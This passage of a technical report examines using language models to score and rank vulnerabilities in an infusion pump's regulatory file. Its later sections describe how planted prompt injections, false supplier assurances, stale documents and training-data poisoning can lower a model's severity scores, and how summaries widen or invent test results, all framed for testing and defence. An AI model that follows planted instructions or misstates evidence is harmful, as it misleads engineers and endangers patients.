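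FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes the tests behind the agency's endorsement of the rubric. Four manufacturers used it to score seven real and seven theoretical vulnerabilities. In three cases, two teams independently scored the same vulnerability, and they agreed on the severity level each time. The participants found the rubric more complicated than CVSS alone but thought it made their scoring more consistent. The test was small, and much of the evidence is the participants' own opinion.

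The endorsement covers using the rubric with CVSS 3.0 for urgent vulnerability disclosures after sale. A manufacturer can also use the rubric in a premarket file, but must justify that choice itself. Using it with version 3.1 shouldn't be a problem, since *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) notes that the two versions' base formulas differ only in how they define rounding.

### How far people disagree

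A fair test of a model needs a human baseline, and people often disagree about CVSS scores. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users. For an attack that intercepts network traffic, about 60% graded the attack vector as "network" and nearly 30% as "adjacent". The same choice changes the score of finding 2 by a full point. On each vulnerability that tested scope, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". One participant admitted picking "physical" for the attack vector to force a low score.

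Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring were more accurate. Over 30% of participants had never read the documents.

Organisations also disagree on scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that scoring tendencies vary by type of organisation. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored at 8.8 and another database scored at 5.5. Under the pump company's rule, engineers using the first score would have to remove the flaw, while those using the second might keep it.

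A fixed scoring method may help reviewers agree on how severe a finding is. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, eight people rated 25 threats using the same rubric, which combined CVSS 4.0 with other factors. Pairs of raters chose the same severity level about 92% of the time. No group worked without the rubric, so the result doesn't show how much it improved agreement.

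### How accurately models assign the grades

The demand for automatic scoring has grown. Since April 2026, NIST, which runs the NVD, has scored only high-priority entries, including flaws that attackers already use and flaws in critical software (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*). The pump's flawed networking library might therefore have no NVD score, and even an existing score wouldn't reflect how the pump uses the library.

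Jafarikhah and colleagues ran the largest test of general-purpose models. They gave six models the public descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and compared the models' grades with the published ones. GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the grades overall. The table compares its results with two baselines. The first is the score a program would get by always choosing the most common grade. The second, from FDA's summary, is how often the NVD and ICS-CERT, a US government team that issued advisories on medical devices, gave a device vulnerability the same grade.

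| Metric | Always the most common grade | GPT-5 matches the published grade | NVD and ICS-CERT agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 73% | 88% | 82% |
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% | 95% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% | 66% |
| Integrity | 37% | 78% | 72% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% | 74% |

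The average in each of the last two columns is about 79%. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the published grades about as often as two expert organisations agreed with each other, although the two comparisons used different vulnerabilities. But 85% for attack complexity is barely better than always answering "low". GPT-5 was also weakest on availability, which is a serious problem for a pump whose alarm has to keep working.

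A vector is correct only if all eight of its grades are correct. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get about 15% of vectors right. Errors tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably higher. For comparison, the NVD and ICS-CERT gave identical vectors to about 37% of the device vulnerabilities.

Using several models doesn't help much. All six models got availability wrong for the same 28.7% of vulnerabilities, and the best combination of their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the errors on descriptions that omit facts such as the privileges an attacker needs. They also found that models did much better when given a vulnerability's public identifier, because the models could recall its published score. A model can't recall a score for a new flaw in the pump, so a manufacturer should test it on private findings.

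With longer reports, models often rate severity too high. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports by outside researchers, who often earn more for severe flaws. At best, a model gave the correct severity level for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every model rated at least 45% of reports too high, whatever the prompt. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models included GPT-4o and several small ones, so current models would probably do better.

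The models made errors because they treated what an attacker might achieve as what the report had shown, confused serious damage with a change of scope, and read missing information as the worst case. In one example, a report showed that someone could change an account's email address without a password. A more capable model assumed the attacker would then take over the account and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers separated the report's claims from the observed effects, the same model gave 4.2.

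MITRE's rubric also uses the worst case when information is missing, but the analyst records that the answer is unknown, so someone can find the answer later. A model that silently assumes the worst leaves no such record. Scores that are too high are a problem even for a safety product, because engineers can't use the ranking to decide what to fix first if nearly every finding scores above 7.0.

### Variation between runs

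No published test appears to measure how much a model's CVSS scores vary when it scores the same finding repeatedly. The closest evidence comes from other security tasks. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested how consistently a model classified 200 add-ons for AI agents by security risk, using the setting that makes output least random. The model's answer changed for 5.5% of the add-ons on a repeat run and for 9% with a reworded prompt.

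In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of the same software each found between 125 and 147 possible flaws. Together they found 243 different ones, but only 56 appeared in all ten scans. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three runs. Grading a known flaw is a narrower task than searching for flaws, so these results probably overstate the variation in CVSS scores.

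When the pump's manufacturer runs its own repeated tests, it should compare the eight grades as well as the overall score, because different combinations of grades can produce the same score. For example, finding 2 scores 7.3 with either low privileges or required user interaction. If a grade changes between runs, an engineer should look up the fact it depends on rather than take the majority answer, which would hide the gap in the documents.

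### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest procedure is to give the model a finding and ask for a score, but it is also the worst, because models can make arithmetic mistakes as well as poor judgements. Feng and colleagues saw two models choose a vector that scores 10.0 and then report 9.8. Before Dixit and colleagues trained a small model for the task, its stated score matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases.

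People make this kind of mistake too. In one of the two-team tests, FDA's summary lists the same vector for both teams but scores of 7.5 and 8.3. The higher score fits only if the second team chose "changed" for scope.

In a better procedure, the model proposes a grade for each metric and ordinary software calculates the score. The model must also quote the passage that supports each grade, or answer "unknown". For the privileges metric in finding 2, it might quote the tester's statement that the command worked without a login. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the report, but an engineer still has to decide whether it supports the grade, since the statement that an attacker "could" control the pump doesn't show that the tester did. The software can also try each alternative grade and mark findings whose scores would cross the 7.0 limit.

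The evidence favours this procedure over asking the model for a score. When Dixit and colleagues calculated scores from the untrained model's vectors, the share of correct severity levels rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. The average error in points also rose, from 1.58 to 2.08, because a score calculated correctly from a wrong vector can still be wrong. After training, the model got the severity level right for 69.9% of vulnerabilities and the whole vector right for 48.8%.

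*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an AI hacking tool that calculates severity scores from the evidence it collects. Its scores differed from experts' by 0.12 points on average, compared with 0.74 when models assigned scores directly. Four of the direct scores were two severity levels away from the experts'. The tool could check what an attack had achieved, which a model reading a short description can't do.

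In the third procedure, experts score every finding, then the model checks their scores for inconsistencies. It might flag that the experts graded integrity differently for findings 1 and 6, although both involve an altered drug library. For a more independent check, the model can grade the findings without seeing the experts' grades, and software can list the differences. Agreement doesn't prove that a grade is right, because the experts and the model may rely on the same incomplete report.

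| Procedure | What a reviewer can check | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a final score | Almost nothing | Bad arithmetic and hidden assumptions | None in the pump's file |
| Model proposes grades and quotations; software calculates | Each grade, its source and the arithmetic | Engineers may approve plausible grades too quickly | Long lists of lower-harm findings |
| Experts score; model looks for inconsistencies | The experts' reasons and every disagreement | Takes more expert time | Findings that affect doses or alarms, or fall near the limit |

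Having experts score first is practical for the pump. Wunder and colleagues report that the median CVSS assessment takes five minutes, so one expert could score ten findings in under an hour, although the MITRE rubric would take longer. A device with 300 findings would take each expert about 25 hours, which makes the second procedure more attractive. No published study has compared all three procedures on a medical device.

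### Rules that override the score

Some findings need action whatever their score. The clearest case is a vulnerability listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, because FDA says manufacturers should design these out. If the pump's networking flaw is in the catalog, the engineers have to remove it even if someone scores it 4.0. Ordinary software can compare the SBOM with the catalog every day, but it will miss the flaw if the SBOM omits the library that contains it.

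The company should add a few rules of its own. A finding that could affect many pumps at once should stay in the product only if someone senior decides it can, because CVSS gives the same score whether an attack reaches one patient or a whole ward. A clinician should assess any finding with a patient-safety flag before anyone can close it. If a penetration tester has already carried out an attack, the model shouldn't be allowed to lower its score on the grounds that the attack is theoretical. An unknown grade should stay at its worst value until someone determines the correct one.

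Software should apply these rules after scoring and outside the model, so they still work when misleading text in the inputs has lowered a score. If an engineer needs an exception, the file should record who approved it and why. The engineer can't get around a rule by asking the model to score the finding again.

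## Testing whether contaminated input has changed the ranking

A model grades findings from the text it receives, so one bad sentence can change the ranking. Suppose the supplier of the pump's update software writes in its security notes that an attack on the update service needs special conditions, but doesn't name them or cite a test. The manufacturer's own penetration tester made the attack work from the hospital network without any special conditions. Given both the notes and the tester's report, the model still changes the attack complexity of finding 2 from low to high.

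The CVSS formula then gives 6.8 instead of 8.1, so the company's 7.0 rule no longer requires the engineers to design out finding 2. The finding falls from second place to seventh, just behind the Wi-Fi password left in sold pumps. Asking the model for quotations doesn't prevent this, because it can accurately quote the supplier's sentence from a real document. The rule about attacks that could reach many pumps might still cover finding 2, but only if someone has marked it as that kind of attack.

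### How a high correlation hides the change

The manufacturer could compare the rankings with and without the supplier's notes. A common measure is Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, which checks every pair of findings to see whether both rankings put them in the same order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Ten findings make 45 pairs. Finding 2 has dropped below findings 3 to 7, so five pairs have changed order and 40 have not:

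Tau = (40 − 5) / 45 = 0.78

That looks like good agreement, and 9 of the 10 findings still have their original scores. The trouble is that tau counts every pair equally and ignores the 7.0 limit. Other changes to the same ranking show how little it reveals about the decision:

| Change | Pairs that change order | Tau | Findings that escape the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 2 falls from 8.1 to 6.8 | 5 | 0.78 | 1 |
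| Finding 7 rises from 7.1 to 8.5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Finding 7 falls from 7.1 to 6.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the last row, the two rankings are identical, but the engineers may leave the Wi-Fi password in pumps that are sold. Longer lists make the problem worse. If one finding out of 300 falls from 2nd place to 150th, tau is still 0.99.

Averages can hide changes in the same way. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models whether pieces of code were vulnerable and changed only the background text. When they attributed code to a senior security engineer instead of a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected almost the same number of vulnerabilities, but 27 verdicts changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that, in recommendation systems, how consistently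 a model ranks reordered lists does not always match how good its recommendations are overall.

### Contamination that nobody intended

Most contamination of the pump's file will probably be accidental. To save time, an engineer might give the model last year's risk file with the scores still in it. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and models show a similar tendency.

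Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted runs. Some prompts included a score from a supposed earlier attempt. The researchers had picked this score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

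The old score came with an attempt number and a note that the text was a revision, so the score may not explain the whole effect. The effect was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points. This is reassuring because code review is the closest of the four tasks to grading vulnerabilities.

A second experiment, by Kapetanovic and colleagues, is more worrying for anyone who reuses a file. They had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when the wrong label was hidden and 11% when it was shown. If last year's file gives finding 2 a score of 5.9, set before the penetration test, the model may be less likely to detect that the score is now wrong.

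Outdated documents cause a related problem. An old requirement for the pump might allow only a logged-in technician to start an update, although the engineers later dropped the login. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice or rules had changed. They gave models one outdated document per question and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without help. Two small models switched to a wrong answer in 30% and 37% of cases with no instruction to trust the document, and in 66% and 75% when instructed to follow it.

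Better models have this problem too. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Outdated software documents had less effect. Even when told to follow them, the four open models in that comparison lost only 17% to 35% of their correct answers. A manufacturer should still avoid prompts such as "use the attached requirements", because they resemble the instruction that did the most damage.

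A risk table from another product might be even harder to spot. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a home pump that a technician can update only by cable, so its risk table correctly grades the attack complexity as high. Because the two products' documents use nearly the same words, a search for "update service" could easily return the wrong table. ClashEval, an earlier study cited in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), found that models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct answer in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the error was implausible, but a grade copied from a sister product is very plausible.

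### Reassuring words and the order of documents

Liu and Gao's own experiment comes closest to the supplier's sentence about special conditions. They had models check C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities using notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

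False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. The answers suggest this is because the models usually looked for a check when a note claimed it was missing, but more often repeated the claim without looking when a note claimed the check was there. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, even though it was able to check most of the assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

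This pattern makes suppliers' documents risky even when the suppliers are honest. Suppliers naturally describe what their products do well, and models reviewing academic papers also respond to presentation. In a case from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), edits to one paper's presentation raised its AI review score from 3 to 6 out of 10, although its experiments and results did not change. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview, reports a larger test in which rewrites that preserved the meaning succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Another study in the overview found an average rise of 0.45 points.

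The manufacturer's own instructions can also affect the result. Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on C and C++, Java and Python code. For C and C++, detection was about 25 percentage points lower on average when the models were told that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays than when they were given a neutral prompt. Warning them that a missed vulnerability could cause a security breach made almost no difference. An engineer who writes "we need to submit on Friday, so please avoid false alarms" could therefore unintentionally lower the pump's scores.

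The table shows the average effect of each kind of background text. Each figure is the difference in detection between the two versions of the text, as a share of detection with a neutral prompt.

| What changed around the code | Average difference in detection |
|---|---|
| How the prompt framed the task or its consequences | 33.2% |
| The result of an earlier security check | 23.5% |
| Who wrote the code | 18.4% |

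These differences were much larger than the variation of about 3.3 percentage points that Shahriar and colleagues found when they repeated the runs on a subset. The background text changed how readily the models called code vulnerable without making them better at telling good code from bad, so correct detections and false alarms rose and fell together. An earlier verdict of "vulnerable" made most models flag more code but made GPT-5.2 flag less, so a manufacturer can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to every score.

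The order of the findings or documents can change the ranking even when every word is the same. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one unchanged film through every position in a list that a model had to rank. For irrelevant films, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. For a model designed to ignore order, the difference was 0.06 places.

The order of criteria in a scoring guide matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even the least biased model chose a different top answer in 21% to 38% of cases when the researchers balanced the order instead of fixing it. The pump's engineers can avoid one of these effects by having the model score each finding in a separate prompt, but they would still have to choose an order for the documents in each prompt.

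### Contamination that someone planted

An attacker can plant false statements, such as a claim in a public vulnerability record that a flaw is hard to exploit, or instructions that tell the model how to behave. Security researchers call the second kind of attack prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. Either kind of text could reach the pump's file through a supplier's document, a vulnerability record or a web page that the model retrieves. A supplier might do this to get a good score, and someone who plans to attack hospitals might do it to keep a flaw in the pump.

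People have already hidden instructions for AI in documents that others rely on. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 academic manuscripts with hidden text meant to influence AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) reports that such prompts have reached published papers. A US judge sanctioned a litigant who hid instructions in a court filing, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026).

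AI peer review is a useful comparison because the model judges a document written by someone who wants a good result. In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden prompts raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. The rise was 4.26 points for one older Gemini model and 0.31 for the most resistant reviewer. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that papers with injected prompts also received fewer negative comments.

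Newer models seem to resist open instructions much better. In the same study, GPT-5.4 raised the scores of only 9.5% of papers that had scored below 8 without the planted text, and ordinary variation between runs could explain some of those increases. Models rarely flag the planted text, though. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that its own review system detected the text in 8 of 50 cases, even though the text strongly influenced all the systems tested.

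Plausible false statements are harder to deal with, because the model has no instruction to refuse. Shahriar and colleagues built a simulated code-review tool in which misleading background text hid up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that a model had detected without it. Liu and Gao describe another study in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review tools, though cruder attempts could backfire by raising suspicion. But they also cite a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models.

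*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar problem with security alerts in a simulated company network. The model dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw even when nobody was trying to mislead it. It dismissed more when fields that an attacker could edit contained false but innocent-sounding explanations.

An attacker could also poison a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant, so an attacker doesn't need many more of them when the dataset is larger.

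The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the part of training a manufacturer controls. If the pump company fine-tunes a model on thousands of old risk files, a few bad ones from a supplier could affect the model. But today's leading models are larger than those in the experiment, and planting a simple behaviour is easier than making a model underrate one kind of flaw in one kind of pump. For most manufacturers, contaminated input documents are a more immediate concern than poisoned training.

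### How well the evidence fits a device file

No published study appears to have tested how contaminated inputs change a CVSS ranking. The experiments above used source code, academic papers, quiz questions, films and simulated alerts, so applying their results to a regulatory file is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the same kinds of text affected models in several different tasks. The effect could differ considerably in size for the pump, because the model also has the penetration tester's report, which contradicts the supplier.

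The most direct evidence is the email-address report that Feng and colleagues restructured. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the restructured report at 4.2. An earlier restructured version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover, scored 2.4. The wording of one field may therefore have moved the score by as much as 1.8 points, more than the 1.3 points that finding 2 lost. This is only one example, and nobody meant to mislead the model.

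### A paired test for the pump

The manufacturer can measure the effect directly by running the model with and without each source. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* used the same paired design to test three models on 12 clinical scenarios, with and without an injected instruction.

Suppose the pump's model receives 12 documents. The engineers fix the model version, settings and instructions, then score the ten findings 20 times with all 12 documents. These runs show how much the scores vary when nothing important has changed. The engineers then remove one document, run the model another 20 times, put the document back, and repeat this for each of the other 11, for a total of 260 runs. Every run should use a new random order for the documents and findings, because otherwise an effect of order could look like an effect of the missing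 document.

Finding 2 might score below 7.0 in 17 of 20 runs with all the documents, but in only 1 of 20 without the supplier's notes. If the notes had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in a million tests. A change from 3 runs to 1 would mean very little, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 60% of the time.

The engineers should decide in advance which results will make them investigate. The table puts the most useful ones first.

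| Result | What to look for | Effect of the supplier's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossings | How often each finding is on the wrong side of 7.0 | Finding 2 escapes the rule |
| Top group | Findings that enter or leave the first three | Finding 4 replaces finding 2 |
| Changed grades | Which of the eight CVSS metrics differs | Attack complexity goes from low to high |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the rankings | Tau is 0.78 |

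Rank correlation is still useful for measuring how stable the whole list is. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The tester shuffles the input many times and calculates Kendall's tau for every pair of resulting lists. A low average means that input order strongly affects the ranking. If the pump's list is already this unstable with all 12 documents, the engineers should fix that before they look for contamination.

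Twelve documents and ten findings give 120 comparisons, so a few will look suspicious by chance. The engineers should repeat the suspicious ones with fresh runs. They should also check that the test can detect a problem. They can make a separate copy of the documents, add a false statement about a finding whose score they know, and see whether the test points to it.

A changed score shows that a document influenced the model, not that the document is wrong. Removing the penetration test report would probably change finding 2 as well, and it should. An engineer has to find the passage responsible and decide whether it is valid evidence. A quick way to find it is to remove half of the document, see whether the effect disappears, and keep halving the part that causes the effect. If a single paragraph out of 64 is responsible, this takes six rounds.

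The test can also miss contamination that appears in two documents. If someone copied the supplier's sentence into last year's risk file, removing either document leaves the other in place and the score stays low. To catch this, the engineers can start with only the primary evidence, such as the design documents, the SBOM and the penetration test report, and add each of the other documents to it separately. The supplier's notes and the old risk file should then each lower the score of finding 2.

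Neither version of the test would detect poisoned training data, because every run uses the same model. The engineers could compare the model's grades with an expert's or with those of another developer's model. For the pump, the expert is the better choice, because the two models may have been trained on some of the same documents.

A test of this size is practical for ten findings but takes a lot of work for 300. The manufacturer could restrict it to findings that affect doses or alarms and findings that one changed grade would push across the limit. Ordinary software can identify the second group. The manufacturer should repeat the test when it adds a new supplier or a new type of document.

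### Keeping bad sources out

The simplest defence is a list of approved sources. A named person decides which documents the model may use for scoring, and the software blocks everything else. This would exclude the home pump's risk table, old emails and most web pages. It wouldn't necessarily exclude the supplier's notes, which the engineers need for other parts of the file. The list could let the model use the notes to describe the update software but not to grade attacks on it.

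A company that needs to search a larger collection can add an automatic filter. Anyone who tests the filter should count the good documents it removes as well as the bad ones. A filter that removes the penetration test report because it disagrees with three supplier documents would do more harm than good. *GuardRAG* (2026), a proposed filter for poisoned documents, reports both figures.

Filters also have a basic weakness because, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, any defence that checks only the surface of the text relies on something the attacker controls. It is therefore safer to approve a document for its source than for how well it reads.

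For superseded documents, Ahmed and colleagues tested a search tool that preferred newer ones. When the dates were accurate, the tool caused the share of correct answers that the models abandoned to fall by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It had little effect when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated document.

Stating when a document stopped applying worked much better. A large Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. Dates alone had little effect, so the pump's engineers should label an old requirement "does not apply from software version 4.2" rather than rely on the model to infer this from two dates.

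### Separating data from instructions

Software can mark supplied documents as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This is worth doing, but it doesn't address false statements. False explanations misled the model in Canale's simulation even though it had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data. Shahriar and colleagues also found that standard prompt defences, such as telling the model to ignore everything except the code, did not stop their attack.

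Training can help more. *SafeReview* trained an AI reviewer against an attacker that kept improving, and that reviewer resisted hidden prompts better than two other versions did. But most pump manufacturers buy their models, so they depend on the developer to do this training.

Fixed rules outside the model offer stronger protection. When Canale used such rules to decide which alerts the model could close, 80% of the detected attacks reached human analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulations, but it dismissed four attacks in three new simulations. The manufacturer's override rules could protect the pump similarly, but only for the findings they cover.

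### Removing old scores

Warning a model to ignore old scores does not reliably prevent them from affecting its results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added a warning to a GPT-4.1 grading task, the old score had about as much effect as before. Asking the model to reason step by step made the effect about 48% larger. In the message-labelling task, however, a warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy. Because the results depend on the task, it is safer to delete old scores before giving the model the documents. The engineers can compare the old and new scores afterwards.

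Reassuring sentences are more difficult because some are true and useful. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, the model detected 10 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities in cases where the assurances had been correct. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't simply delete every favourable statement by a supplier.

### A second analysis from primary evidence

It is better to check each claim separately before the model scores anything. Liu and Gao first tried changing the prompt to present each assurance as a claim to verify. Accuracy on functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. They then used one request to check every claim against the code and a second to judge the function, given a list of the claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's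 accuracy from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. For another model the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

In earlier trials, showing the contradicted claims worked better than removing them. The pump's engineers could do the same by having a separate run compare the supplier's notes with the penetration test report. The scoring run would then receive the supplier's sentence along with a note that the tester had needed no special conditions. This check requires something to compare the claim with, and the manufacturer may have no documents that could confirm or contradict a supplier's statement about its own factory.

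For the most dangerous findings, someone should also repeat the scoring without the supplier's notes, old scores or any earlier AI output. *Beyond Imitation* offers some support for this separation. One review system changed its scores only slightly when a paper contained planted text, possibly because its final reviewer never received that text. The researchers did not test this explanation. Preferably, a person should do the second scoring, because the same model may misread the same evidence twice.

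In the second analysis, finding 2 returns to 8.1. The engineers should then ask the supplier which special conditions it meant. Perhaps the attack works only when a maintenance setting is on, and the tester's pump had it on. If the supplier can demonstrate this, and hospitals normally keep the setting off, the engineers may have reason to reconsider the grade. They would have to cite the demonstration in the file, because the supplier's original sentence doesn't support the lower score.

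## Writing summaries and safety cases from the evidence

After scoring the findings and adding controls, the manufacturer has to explain the results to people who were not involved. Its summaries condense the test reports, and its safety case uses those reports to argue that the pump is acceptably safe. A model can draft both in minutes. An error in a summary can easily become evidence in the safety case, because the engineer who writes the argument may never open the original report.

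### How a summary can change a test result

Suppose the engineers have added controls against altered drug libraries and network floods, and a penetration tester has retested the pump. The table pairs three sentences from the tester's report with sentences a model might write from them.

| Tester's report | Model's summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "With one pump connected, the alarm reached the nurses' station throughout a ten-minute flood of traffic." | "The alarm reached the nurses' station during a network flood." | The model dropped a test condition |
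| "The pump rejected all 12 altered drug libraries that we sent over Wi-Fi." | "The pump rejects altered drug libraries." | The model widened the claim |
| "We did not test libraries loaded by cable." | "The tester found no issues with libraries loaded by cable." | The model turned "not tested" into a result |

The missing condition matters because a ward may have 20 pumps on one network, and some of their alarms might not get through a flood of network traffic that a single pump withstood. The sentence about the cable is true in a sense, because the testers would not find a problem they didn't look for.

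Someone who reads only the summary could reasonably close finding 6 (the altered library loaded by cable), although nobody has tested the control. A search for invented numbers or documents wouldn't catch this.

### Conclusions that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden claims when they summarise research. They had 10 models summarise abstracts and medical articles, then compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

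One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original study found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, without mentioning dose or duration.

The models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the experts' summaries.

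Asking for accuracy didn't reliably help. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts added a broad conclusion that the original lacked, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

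Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. They didn't test this. A manufacturer should test its own instructions on its own reports rather than assume that "be accurate" works. Reducing the randomness of the output looks more promising. At the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a common higher setting.

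The definition is strict, since "coffee does not increase" is a normal way to report that it did not do so in a study. But strictness suits a safety file, because changing "the pump rejected the library" to "the pump rejects the library" turns a test result into a claim about every pump the company sells.

The models in this study date from March 2025 or earlier, but there is some evidence that later models share the tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated broad scientific statements more highly than scientists or the public did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, whereas the people clearly did not. This is evidence about the model's preferences, not about summaries it wrote.

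### Omissions and inventions in clinical summaries

Studies of hospital records are useful for comparison because a doctor may act on a summary without opening the full record, as a reviewer might with a device file. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. In each pair, physicians wrote one summary and GPT-4o wrote the other, which nobody edited. Eight clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which was which.

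The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians'. Two clinicians read each summary, and both said they would trust it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and in 85.3% when the model had. The total scores did not differ, because the model's summaries gained points for being concise. A manufacturer that tests summaries of its own reports should keep the completeness and conciseness scores separate, since being concise doesn't make up for omitting a finding.

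Omissions were also a leading complaint in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they cited missing or confusing information more often than invented information. But one invented detail could have affected treatment. The model described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate". The same substitution in the pump's file could change which findings a manager reads first.

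Published error rates vary too much to give a manufacturer a useful figure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on LLM summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also describes a review of 30 studies. Only two of them tested their models on data from an independent source, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

Small models can do badly even after fine-tuning. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models invented details at rates of 23% to 25% when they summarised reports on blood clot removal in stroke patients. Nearly half of the invented details concerned which side of the body the blood vessel was on. "Left" and "right" both appear constantly in such reports, so the wrong word is plausible. Software versions 4.1 and 4.2 could be just as easy to confuse in the pump's test reports.

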